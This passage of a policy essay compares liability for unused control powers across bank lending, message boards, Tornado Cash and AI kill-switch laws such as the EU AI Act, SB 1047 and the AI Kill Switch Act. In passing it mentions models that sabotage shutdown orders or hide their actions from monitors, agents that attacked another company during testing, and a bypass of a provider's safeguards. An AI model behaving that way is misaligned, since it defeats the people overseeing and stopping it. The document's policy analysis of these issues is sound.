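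Lenders nevertheless took the phrase about capacity seriously. Strasser and Rodosevich cite reports that the average clean-up cost $25 million, so a bank could lose far more than it had lent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Courts* reported warnings that loans to petrol stations, plant nurseries and small factories would become more expensive or impossible to get. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the lenders had offered no evidence for such fears, and the Court declined to hear Fleet's appeal.

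In 1992 the EPA adopted a rule that protected lenders unless they actually took part in management, but a court later struck it down because the EPA had no authority to issue it. Congress then put much the same rule into the Superfund law in 1996. *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries* (Buzbee, 1996) reports that Congress did this in a spending act several thousand pages long, with almost no public debate.

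The amended law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, removed lenders' liability for influence they don't use. A lender doesn't count as taking part in management just because it could influence how a site is run, or has a right to control the site that it never uses. Lenders lose their protection if they take over decisions about environmental compliance, or if they run most of the site's operations as a manager would. They can still use most of their influence without becoming liable, including by inspecting the site, giving financial advice and requiring the borrower to deal with a spill.

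Buzbee predicted that banks would use it less. They would still have some reason to investigate, because contaminated land is poor security and a borrower with a large clean-up bill may not repay. But that reason is weak if the loan is short or the borrower has plenty of other assets. He also recognized that the old rule might have backfired, since a lender that feared liability for supervising its borrowers might have stopped supervising them. Nobody could tell from the legal arguments which effect was larger.

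### Pollution after the 1996 Act

Economists were also divided. In Pitchford's 1995 model, making lenders liable raises the cost of borrowing, which leaves firms with less to spend on preventing pollution. In other models, liable lenders monitor their borrowers more closely, so pollution falls.

Aymeric Bellon used the 1996 Act to test these predictions in a draft of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021). The Eleventh Circuit covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so the Act made the most difference to lenders with security over plants in those three states. Bellon compared changes at those states' plants after 1996 with changes at plants in the rest of the country. If pollution had fallen by 10 percent elsewhere but by only 2 percent in the three states, for example, Bellon would have attributed the difference to the Act. The data matched EPA records of each plant's toxic releases and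 violations with confidential census data on its production, jobs and costs.

The Census Bureau published a newer version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), with revised figures. Firms whose lenders faced less liability polluted more and cut their investment in pollution-control technology by 14.7 percent. Their production and employment changed only slightly. Lenders that faced more liability charged more for loans and may also have lent for shorter periods, which would let them check on borrowers more often before deciding whether to renew.

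The 2021 draft had estimated a much larger fall in one kind of pollution control, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. But several of the draft's checks suggest that lenders were the cause. Pollution rose most at firms that were deep in debt or close to bankruptcy. These firms can't easily switch lenders and are the most likely to leave a lender with the clean-up bill. Pollution also rose most for highly toxic chemicals, which are more likely to lead to a Superfund clean-up. Smokestack emissions, which the Superfund rules at issue did not cover, did not change.

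Because the comparison is based on three states, something else that happened there could explain the result. Bellon found no sign that pollution was already diverging before 1996, and 12 measures of the states' economies, taxes and public finances did not diverge afterwards. The comparison may even understate the effect, because lenders in other states also worried about the 1990 ruling. A more serious limitation is that the study measures what happened when lenders stopped fearing liability, after they had had six years to work out how to inspect a factory and price the risk. A legislature that introduced lender liability for the first time might see more confusion and less monitoring.

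### Why lenders seem to have used their power

The operator in the first example avoided liability by never buying a stop. A bank already has the power to intervene, so it would have to give that power up to avoid liability. Suppose a borrower's waste causes $2,000 of harm a year, and the bank can reduce this to $600 by spending $300 on inspections and pressure. Giving up the power would make the bank's loan less secure, which would cost the bank an amount *V* each year.

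| The bank's choice | Yearly cost under a capacity test | Yearly cost under the 1996 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the power and ignore the waste | $2,000 | $0 |
| Keep the power and press the borrower to deal with the waste | $900 | $300 |
| Give up the power | *V* | *V* |

Under the capacity test, the bank presses the borrower if *V* is more than $900 and gives up the power if *V* is less. Under the 1996 Act, the bank ignores the waste, at least if it doesn't threaten repayment of the loan. Replacing the capacity test with the Act therefore raises the harm from $600 to $2,000 if *V* is high. If *V* is low, the harm stays the same because the bank doesn't intervene under either rule.

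Bellon's results fit a high *V*, and there is good reason to expect one. To avoid liability under the Eleventh Circuit's test, a bank would have had to release its security or stay out of a struggling borrower's finances just when its money was most at risk. Paying a little for an environmental consultant was usually better.

The evidence that banks did this is indirect. Bellon lacked good data on firms' loans in 2021, and the later finding about loan prices may have an explanation in which banks were less active. If a bank charges dirty firms more, some will clean up to get a cheaper loan, even if nobody from the bank visits the plant. The bank is then using its power over the loan's terms rather than its power to interrupt. The result is the same for people living near the plant, but the difference matters for AI because a provider can likewise change the price or conditions of its service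 without watching each agent.

### Loans that banks refused

Some banks did give up their power. Erdevig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, described Midwestern banks that were generally unwilling to lend to businesses involved with hazardous materials. Banks were also releasing security on existing loans and refusing to take possession of property when borrowers defaulted. One bank's main security was a scrapyard, so it recovered what it could from the borrower's other assets and took a loss on the rest.

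The banks were reacting to more than the capacity test, so their reaction is not strong evidence against it. A bank that took possession of a scrapyard became its owner, and before 1996 an owner could be liable whether or not it influenced anyone. In an earlier case, a Maryland bank that had taken over a waste dump after the borrower defaulted had to pay more than half a million dollars in clean-up and court costs. The Midwestern banks were also outside the Eleventh Circuit, although the ruling had unsettled lenders everywhere.

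The best figures on refused loans come from a survey of 1,322 small firms, reported in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996). Slightly more than one in ten of the firms that had applied for a loan said environmental liability had made it harder to raise money. About a fifth of that group, or roughly 2 percent of applicants, said a lender had rejected them on environmental grounds.

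Riskier firms were more likely to be rejected at least once, but in general they were no less likely to get the full amount they wanted. The exceptions were manufacturers and, perversely, firms that wanted to borrow for pollution-control equipment or other environmental compliance. Firms in the second group found it harder to overcome a lender's worries about risk. This is close to what Pitchford's model predicted.

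The survey may miss some of the damage, because firms that expect a refusal don't apply. Among the firms that had not sought a loan, the riskier ones were more likely to cite environmental liability as a reason. But the survey covered all kinds of environmental liability, and firms blamed their own compliance costs more often than lenders' fears.

Together with the small changes in production that Bellon found, these results suggest that the lenders' warnings were exaggerated but not baseless. Not every refusal to lend harms society. If a plant is likely to leave a clean-up bill larger than everything it will ever earn, a bank that turns it down for that reason is doing what the rule was meant to encourage. The harm comes when clean firms can't borrow because checking that they are clean would be too expensive for a bank. Small firms are the most exposed, since an inspection costs nearly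 as much for a small loan as for a large one.

### From banks to AI companies

Liability for unused power would have the same effect on an AI company only if the company would lose more by giving up the power than by using it, and many operators would not. The catering firm's owner can delete her stop button in a minute, whereas a bank that releases its mortgage puts the whole loan at risk. She has some reason to keep the button, because it also protects her from her agent's mistaken orders. Using the figures from the first example, she would keep it under a capacity test if it prevented more than €900 a year of her own losses. But if the agent mainly endangers other people, such as the bakery, she is better off without it, like the website owners and software developers who had little to lose by giving up control.

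Providers are more like banks. A provider that runs a model on its own servers gets both its income and its control from that arrangement. It could escape a capacity test by publishing the model for anyone to download, but it would then lose much of the revenue that makes the model worth building. The comparison doesn't apply to companies that publish their models anyway.

Another difference is that the lender was never the only party liable. The printing company that filled the drums was strictly liable for cleaning them up, and the claim against its lender mattered because the company was bankrupt. Bellon's study therefore supports adding a capacity test for a second, richer party to strict liability for the first, but not using a capacity test as the only rule. For AI agents, this would mean holding the operator strictly liable and making the provider liable as well if it could have prevented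 the harm. The bakery would then have a claim against the catering firm whether or not the firm kept its button. If the firm could not pay, the bakery would have a second claim against a provider that could have prevented the harm.

Much of a lender's influence comes from the conditions it sets before it lends money. A provider could similarly refuse to connect an agent to a company card without a spending cap, or require approval before the agent cancels anything. Drums leak for years, so a bank has time to send an inspector, while an agent can cancel a reservation before anybody notices. Liability for unused power can still work on fast agents if the liable company can set such conditions in advance. It would achieve little against a company that can only halt an agent that is already running.

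The liable company must also be able to tell safe customers from dangerous ones. A provider can examine how agents use its model, as far as customer confidentiality allows. A card issuer sees only the payments, so it would not have seen that the flour was cancelled. If the law made the issuer liable because it could have blocked the card, the issuer would probably charge every business with an agent a little more, which would not make any of the agents safer.

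Finally, using the power must not itself create liability. The Eleventh Circuit's test was flawed because a lender's involvement in a borrower's finances could count towards making it liable. Under a similar test, an AI provider might choose not to monitor its customers' agents. Congress solved this problem by listing things that lenders may do without becoming liable, but it also removed liability for doing nothing. A legislature could write a similar list to protect providers that inspect, warn or restrict their customers, and still hold providers liable if they had good reason to intervene and did not.

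Some providers would react as some banks did and turn away small customers that are not worth the cost of checking. The catering firm might then be unable to get an agent that works overnight, or might have to accept one with a spending cap and no power to cancel orders. Those limits would inconvenience the firm slightly, but with them in place the bakery would have kept its flour.

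## Message boards and smart contracts: giving up control to avoid liability

Most American banks kept their power over polluting borrowers because a loan without security is worth less. The online services of the early 1990s could avoid liability more easily, by keeping the power to delete their users' messages but never using it.

CompuServe, one of the largest of these services, carried a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism called Rumorville. The newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The makers of a rival newsletter sued CompuServe over an issue that called their product a "scam". In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared the company to a library or a newsstand, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knows, or has reason to know, what the publication contains. CompuServe neither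 knew nor had reason to know, so it won. The judge accepted that CompuServe could have refused to carry Rumorville at all.

Its competitor Prodigy marketed itself to families. It published rules for its message boards, ran software that screened messages for offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused a Long Island brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud in a share offering. The brokerage sued for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge held that Prodigy was a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints, because it had chosen to control what appeared on its boards. (The brokerage's founder and its president both later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

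Both companies could have removed the offending words. Prodigy lost because it had used that power on other messages, so the judge was applying an exercise test. The test was harsh, because a little moderation made the company liable for everything it missed. Prodigy's members posted about 60,000 messages a day. If six of those were defamatory and moderators caught five, Prodigy would be liable for the sixth.

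| Rule | Posts a day the service is liable for if it doesn't moderate | If it moderates |
|---|---|---|
| *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* together | 0 | 1 |
| Liability for every defamatory post | 6 | 1 |
| Immunity | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, moderation spares five people a day from defamation but gets the service sued. The judge in Prodigy's case answered this objection by saying that customers would pay more for a controlled service, which would make up for the extra liability. That might be true of a service whose customers care a lot about moderation, but the extra income would have to cover claims as large as Stratton Oakmont's.

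### Section 230 and its price

In February 1996, nine months after the ruling, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. One of its stated aims is to "remove disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies". The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and it separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

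This is the third row of the table. Immunity removes the penalty for moderating, but it doesn't give a service any legal reason to moderate. Services that depend on advertisers or families have commercial reasons to moderate, but a site that profits from abuse has none.

The courts also read the immunity broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), somebody had posted advertisements for T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of a man who had nothing to do with the posts. He received death threats and repeatedly asked the company for help. A federal appeals court held that the company was immune even after he told it about the posts, so the newsstand's duty to act on what it knows no longer applied online. Matthew Herrick also lost his case against the dating app Grindr in 2019. He alleged that a former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send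 more than a thousand men to his home and workplace, and that the company had ignored about a hundred complaints.

The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes argue that such immunity protects companies that could easily stop serious abuse and choose not to. They would limit it to services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about. The court in *Zeran* had already made the main argument against such a duty. It reasoned that a service liable after a complaint would delete almost anything people complained about, since it gains little by defending a stranger's message. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because pausing a purchasing agent for an hour after a complaint usually only delays an order of flour, while deleting true criticism harms the public.

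The two rulings are good evidence of what the law rewarded, but they don't show that any service moderated less because of it. *Stratton Oakmont* was one trial judge's decision, and Congress replaced its rule before anyone could measure the effect, acting on a sensible prediction that the rule would discourage moderation. The amount of moderation since 1996 doesn't prove that Section 230 caused it either, because the web grew so much in the same years that there is no good baseline for comparison.

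### Code that nobody can halt

CompuServe could always have started to moderate. Some software developers have given up control permanently.

A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It runs automatically when someone sends it a request. Its developers may keep an *administrator key*, a secret code that lets them change the program, pause it or sometimes move the money in it. If they remove the key's powers, nobody can restore them, and the program runs for as long as the blockchain does.

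Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 100 Ether, into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret code. Anyone with the code can later withdraw the same amount to a new account, and observers can't tell which deposit it came from. Such services are called mixers. Thieves use them, and so do people who want privacy, because anyone who learns who owns a blockchain account can read its whole payment history.

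The developers gave up control of the pools in May 2020. First they held a "ceremony" that combined 1,114 contributions to generate the cryptographic keys the system uses to check withdrawals. According to The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony* (2020), only members of the project had taken part before, and an attacker would now have to compromise every participant to corrupt the result. A week later the developers updated the contracts to remove their own powers over them. Roman Storm, one of the three founders, called the result "completely trustless and unstoppable" in an interview for CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020).

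In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute let the government block foreigners' "property", and Judge Willett (2024), writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something a person can own. Nobody could alter the pools, remove them or exclude anyone from using them, so he concluded that they were not property. He added that the sanctions didn't stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

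The court ruled as it did partly because no one controlled the pools, but the case was about what the government could block, not who should be responsible for the harm. Willett also distinguished the pools from other Tornado Cash contracts that the developers could still disconnect.

### The founder who kept running the rest

That distinction matters in the criminal case against Storm, whom prosecutors charged in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. He replied that users controlled their own funds throughout. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges. She told the parties that "a control requirement is not in the statute" and that she would not add one, L33tz reported in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*.

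In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the claim that he should have registered the business with the Treasury, leaving the claim that he knew it was moving criminal money. In *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev’s motion to dismiss*, written before the trial, Coin Center, an advocacy group that supported Storm, argued that control should decide who has to register. But it conceded that the charge of knowingly transmitting criminal funds might stand anyway, because that charge doesn't depend on the registration rules. It thought this charge would be harder to prove, since prosecutors would have to show his state of mind.

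Prosecutors built their case on what the founders did around the pools. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that the founders paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits. They also ran a website that made the pools easy to use, and created a register of "relayers", third parties who pay the network's fee on a withdrawal so that the new account doesn't need traceable money. Prosecutors maintain that the founders "exercised control over most aspects of Tornado Cash", according to DL News' *Prosecutors continue to pursue Roman Storm despite DOJ guidance*.

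One dispute at the trial was about how the founders responded after hackers stole $625 million from a gaming network in March 2022. They blocked accounts on the sanctions list from using the website, but didn't block deposits made by typing commands directly. Blockworks' *Hacker, IRS agent take Storm trial stand as government winds down case* reported that an investigator compared this to shutting only one of a building's two doors, which keeps nobody out. The comparison is fair, but it also helps the defence, because after 2020 the founders could no longer lock the pools themselves. They could still have closed the website and stopped taking money from the business.

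Failla pressed the government on this point at a hearing in April 2026. L33tz, whose account *Acquittal For Storm* is sympathetic to the defence, reports that she asked whether Storm's crime was failing to shut the service down. The prosecutor answered that Storm could have avoided committing a crime by shutting it down or by withdrawing from the operation himself. On that theory, Storm is guilty because of what he kept doing after he knew criminals were using the service, not because he could have shut it down. Failla was uneasy about convicting somebody merely for keeping a business going while knowing that some customers misused it. The Block reported in August 2026, in *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, that she had still not ruled on his request for an acquittal and that a second trial on the two undecided charges would start on 26 April 2027.

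In 2024 a Dutch court, less receptive to the idea of unstoppable code, convicted another founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering. It reasoned that Tornado Cash worked exactly as its makers had designed it. Pertsev appealed. If the court's reasoning is right, giving up the key can't excuse the person who did so, because that was one of the design choices they are responsible for.

### Why developers give up their keys

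Some evidence suggests that Tornado Cash's developers wanted to avoid liability. Storm told CoinDesk in 2020 that they could be blamed for little now that the code executed itself. A year earlier, guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes unit had suggested that services that never hold customers' money don't count as money transmitters, so not holding it had a legal advantage. Failla said at the hearing that the team's internal messages showed concern about criminal liability, but that this didn't prove anyone was liable.

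But the developers also had a good security reason to give up their keys. While they held the keys, they controlled the users' money. Users had to trust that the developers wouldn't steal it, and that nobody would steal the keys or force the developers to hand them over. An expert witness for the prosecution accepted that making the pools unalterable could reduce the ways to attack them. It also created another risk for users, because developers who can't change a contract can't fix a mistake in it.

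The founders kept the parts of the service that they could still develop and profit from. They might have done this to shed liability while giving up as little as possible, but the choice fits equally well with only wanting to protect users from insiders, since the website never held anyone's money. One team's decision, made for several reasons at once, can't show how much the law contributed. Finding that out would require comparing similar developers under different rules, as Bellon did with lenders in different states. His is the only causal estimate among these cases, and it suggests that liability made lenders use their power more, not less.

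### Exemptions for developers without control

American policy has moved towards rewarding developers who give up control. In August 2025, the month of Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official announced that the department would not approve new money transmitting charges where software is "truly decentralised" and the accused lacks "custody and control" of users' assets. The department can still bring other charges if there is criminal intent.

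Two bills would put similar protection into law. The House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets, by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. It would exempt developers from money transmitter rules if they have neither the legal right nor the independent ability to move users' assets. A second, bipartisan bill to protect developers from prosecution followed in February 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Both were still before Congress that spring.

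The case for an exemption is strong when a developer publishes a program and leaves. She can't check the identity of users she never meets, and a licensing law written for firms that hold customers' money makes little sense for her. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, warned in Storm's case that the government could otherwise prosecute any developer whose code a stranger later misuses. But these exemptions apply a capacity test in reverse, excusing a developer who can't control the money now, regardless of whether she could easily have kept some control or why she gave it up.

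The definition of control also matters, because a developer can keep the power to pause a program without keeping the power to take users' money. Some lending services on blockchains have a guardian who can stop new loans but can't prevent customers from withdrawing what they own. This protects users from theft by insiders almost as well as an unalterable contract does, and the guardian can still act if outsiders try to steal. If a court treated the pause switch as control, developers would have a reason to leave it out. Congress could prevent this by stating that a power to pause doesn't disqualify anyone from the exemption. Users of a privacy service might still object, since a government could order the guardian to use the switch against them.

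### An operator's choice

An AI agent is harder to put beyond anyone's control than a smart contract. It needs a model, a server and accounts with other companies, and somebody can usually cut off each of these, though not a model that has been published for anyone to download. But an operator can give up part of her control. The catering firm's owner could put €50,000 into a smart contract that pays any wholesaler whose invoice her agent approves, and then destroy the key. She could still switch off the agent, but she couldn't recall payments it had already approved.

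Suppose first that courts treated operators of AI agents as the New York courts treated message boards. An owner who spent ten minutes each evening checking her agent's orders would be liable for the mistakes she missed, while one who never checked would not be. Owners would therefore have a reason to keep the stop button but avoid learning anything that might require them to use it. Section 230 would not solve this problem, because it covers information provided by somebody else, and cancelling the bakery's flour is an act by the owner's own agent.

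If the law instead copied the proposed exemptions, she would do better to choose an agent she couldn't halt. The risk of losing money on mistaken orders would discourage her, but she could limit her losses by putting less money into the contract. The bakery couldn't protect itself this way, since its loss doesn't depend on how much money the firm put at risk.

Under the theory behind Storm's conviction, the owner couldn't disclaim responsibility by pointing to the one part of the agent she had made unalterable, because she would still be paying for it, setting its goals and keeping what it earned. But that theory also requires knowledge. Storm continued after the FBI had publicly attributed the 2022 theft to North Korea, whereas the owner was asleep and didn't know that her agent was cancelling other people's orders. She would resemble him only if the bakery rang at seven in the morning and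 she left the agent running, so a rule based on what she knew could make her pay for the second night's flour but not the first night's.

Civil courts don't need proof of knowledge, and they could treat an operator's destruction of her key as the careless act. Her reasons for destroying it would then matter. Suppose ten small caterers pool their money and let one agent buy for all of them. They may sensibly want to prevent any member, including the one who runs the agent, from diverting the funds. That justifies removing her power to withdraw the money, but not her power to stop the next order. If she gave up both, she would have to explain why the members needed protection from her ability to pause the agent.

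## Laws that require the ability to stop an AI system

If an owner gets rid of her stop button, a legislature can make the button compulsory. Perez notes that the US Congress did this to railroads in 1893, when it required trains to have brakes with which the engineer "can control its speed". Until then, brakemen had climbed along the roofs of moving freight cars to turn a hand wheel on each one. Under the same statute, if a train without the required brakes hurt a railroad employee, the company could not argue that he had accepted the danger by taking the job. Most laws and bills on stopping AI require a way to stop the system but do nothing to help people it injures.

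### The European Union's stop button

The EU AI Act's rules on stopping apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it while it is running. Those people must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (article 14(4)(e)). The provider can leave some of these safeguards to the deployer, but must identify them before selling the system.

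A safe state is harder to define for software than for a machine tool. If the catering firm's agent halts after cancelling the bakery's flour reservation but before making one for the firm, neither business has flour reserved.

The deployer (the Act's word for the operator) decides who may use the stop button. Article 26 requires it to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night clerk who had to call the owner before stopping the system would lack that authority. The Act does not give outsiders such as the bakery access to the button.

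Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe, and to suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case it must also promptly tell the provider or distributor and the regulator. This duty depends on what the deployer has reason to know, so it resembles Britain's rule for automated vehicles more than a capacity test. It sets no time limit in minutes or hours, and if an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, suspending it can only prevent further deletions.

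An amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to sell early.

None of this would have helped the bakery, because buying flour isn't a listed use. The catering firm's owner would not need a stop button even in 2028, unless she let the same agent sort job applications. A lawyer could argue that the cancellation threatened the bakery's fundamental right to property, but that would matter only if the agent were high-risk.

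The Act also has no rules on compensation. Regulators can fine a company that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower), but the victim receives none of it. People can complain to a regulator, but any claim for damages depends on other laws, under which a breach of these duties may help the victim. Under the Product Liability Directive, discussed earlier, courts can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule. German law lets victims claim damages from anyone who breaches a statute meant to protect people like them, though courts have yet to decide whether articles 14 and 26 are such statutes.

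It is also unsettled whether a deployer that staffs the stop button becomes liable for losses instead of the provider. A provider could blame the overseer, much as prosecutors blamed Rafaela Vasquez after the Uber crash. In October 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the Act through the European Parliament, discussed with Jahangir the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system and the case for new European rules.

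### Copies that a developer can't switch off

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous.

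The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. This exemption would have given most developers little financial reason to publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it has learned in training, which anyone can use to run a copy. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year maintaining the shutdown system and earns $400 million a year running the model for customers. If it published the weights but kept its service, it would still need the system and would save nothing. Closing the service as well would save $5 million but give up $400 million. Only a developer that earned very little from running its own model would have gained.

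The rest of SB 1047 made publishing a model riskier. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent their models, including copies and modified versions, from causing catastrophes, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Reasonable care is harder to show after releasing a model that nobody can recall. So the bill as a whole would probably not have rewarded publication, and many of its critics feared that it would discourage developers from publishing.

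Strict liability could remove the reward more directly if it still applied after a developer published its model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a template bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, to give them a reason to make the models safe before release. Developers could not shift the cost to others by contract. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. It probably would if developers also had to pay for harm done by downloaded copies, because they can't repair or halt a stranger's copy and would have to price that risk before releasing anything. Whether the public would lose depends on how dangerous the unreleased models are. The bill would leave existing negligence claims in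 place, so the bakery could still sue the catering firm's owner if she had been careless.

The main U.S. federal proposal on the ability to stop an AI system is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop the model | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Companies that run such models, offer them to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earn at least $500 million a year from them |
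| What they must be able to stop | Training, and all copies they control | The model as a whole, and access by particular users or accounts |
| Who can order a stop | A court, if the attorney general sued | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency-order rules |

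The federal bill would probably not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, at least at first. The Secretary would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how companies release their weights. A company that already earns $500 million from hosting a model would rarely give up that income to avoid the duty, just as most banks kept their security interests in polluted factories.

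The bill is less clear about a company that publishes its model's weights and also runs a service. The company would have to be able to shut down "such technology", and the duty isn't limited to copies the company controls, as it was in SB 1047. Read literally, the duty is impossible to meet once other people have the model. Officials would probably apply it only to the company's own service, but Congress could easily write that limit into the bill.

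The Secretary could order a company to act only after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in losses, but some involve no damage, such as a model sabotaging an order to shut it down or hiding its actions from a monitor. The Secretary could therefore act before a catastrophe if such behavior were detected first. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes what sounds like a broader power, over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

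Incidents during structured testing do not count under the bill, which is a serious gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the Secretary would have had no power to intervene. Others could reply that agents inside another company's computers have left the test, but the bill's wording does not settle this. The text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that the attackers were its own agents.

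In the catering firm's case, the provider might have to be able to suspend the firm's account, but the bill would not require it to do so at 1:10 a.m. The Secretary could not order a suspension either, because the agent was still pursuing the owner's goal of filling the shelves, though by a method she had not chosen, and the loss from the bakery's missing flour was far less than $100 million. The bakery would have no claim under the bill, and the government would keep any penalties.

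A company can also easily satisfy a duty of this kind on paper, for example with a shutdown system that works in an annual test but has nobody watching at night. LawAI, a legal research institute, made a related criticism of an early version of SB 1047. It wanted AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause whether or not the attorney general could prove that a safety plan was inadequate. Otherwise, it argued, companies would ask which boxes to check instead of what would make their systems safe.

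*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". But bills on kill switches were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any that this Congress does not pass will lapse when a new one convenes in January 2027.

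### How rarely anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined forty laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how several parties should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep, and when the system may run again. The AI Kill Switch Act would do somewhat better on records by requiring a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and activity data, but it contains no procedure for restarting the system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the veto of SB 1047, state bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

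The lack of rules seems to matter, because nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of the incidents Perez examined. He had two language models from different laboratories code the incidents independently. He fixed the protocol in advance, which kept him from adjusting his categories to suit the results. Using two models helps to expose unclear cases, but both may misread the same report in the same way.

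The reports themselves are a bigger problem. An agent that somebody halts after its first odd order rarely makes the news, so the true share of systems that people stop is probably higher than 20 percent. Reporters may also leave out who switched the system off. Some harms are complete at once, as when a chatbot gives a customer false information, so stopping the system would not necessarily have helped in the cases where nobody did.

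Perez separates cases that lack authority, which are mostly economic harms, from cases that lack technical means, which mostly involve agents. The bakery's case belongs in both groups. The bakery had no authority to halt another firm's agent, and the agent's owner had the authority but no alarm to wake her. A law that supplied only authority or only a better stop button would leave one of these problems unsolved.

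Perez proposes that whoever controls a point where an agent can be halted, from the model to the hardware, should have to maintain the ability to halt it there. Authorities would gain emergency power to order a stop at the level of infrastructure, such as data centres, and an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including backups that do not depend on AI, because he regards failure in complex systems as normal.

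In the catering firm's case, such a law would require the owner, the provider and the wholesaler each to have a working way to cut the agent off. The wholesaler's would have been the most useful, because the wholesaler could see the cancellation. But the duty would be expensive if it applied equally to a wholesaler with two staff and to a cloud company. It also wouldn't determine who pays for the flour.

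A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make human control mechanisms one factor in deciding whether an AI model is defective. An injured person could then use the lack of a stop mechanism as evidence for her claim. This would remove the advantage a provider could gain under a capacity test by leaving the mechanism out.

### Stopping the wrong agent

Stopping a system can also do damage. Perez points out that an escalator halts immediately for anyone who presses the button, so a prankster can injure the riders. The people who depend on an AI system may be spread across the world.

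In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a new model to the public, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using that model and a less restricted version of it. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, even though the order did not apply to Americans. A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order. The company trained a filter against that method and restored general access on 1 July, more than two weeks after the withdrawal. It maintained that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific security finding, so it is hard to judge who was right.

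Liability affects how readily companies stop their AI agents. Suppose a provider sees signs of a fault that has a 10 percent chance of causing €2 million of harm to outsiders. It could prevent the harm by halting all 10,000 customers' agents for a night, at a cost of €50 per customer. The halt would cost €500,000 and save €200,000 on average, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. But if the provider must compensate the outsiders and owes its customers nothing for the interruption, it will halt the agents anyway, unless it fears losing too much business. If it can identify 100 suspicious accounts and suspend only those, the cost falls to €5,000. This supports the AI Kill Switch Act's emphasis on graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or suspending one account.

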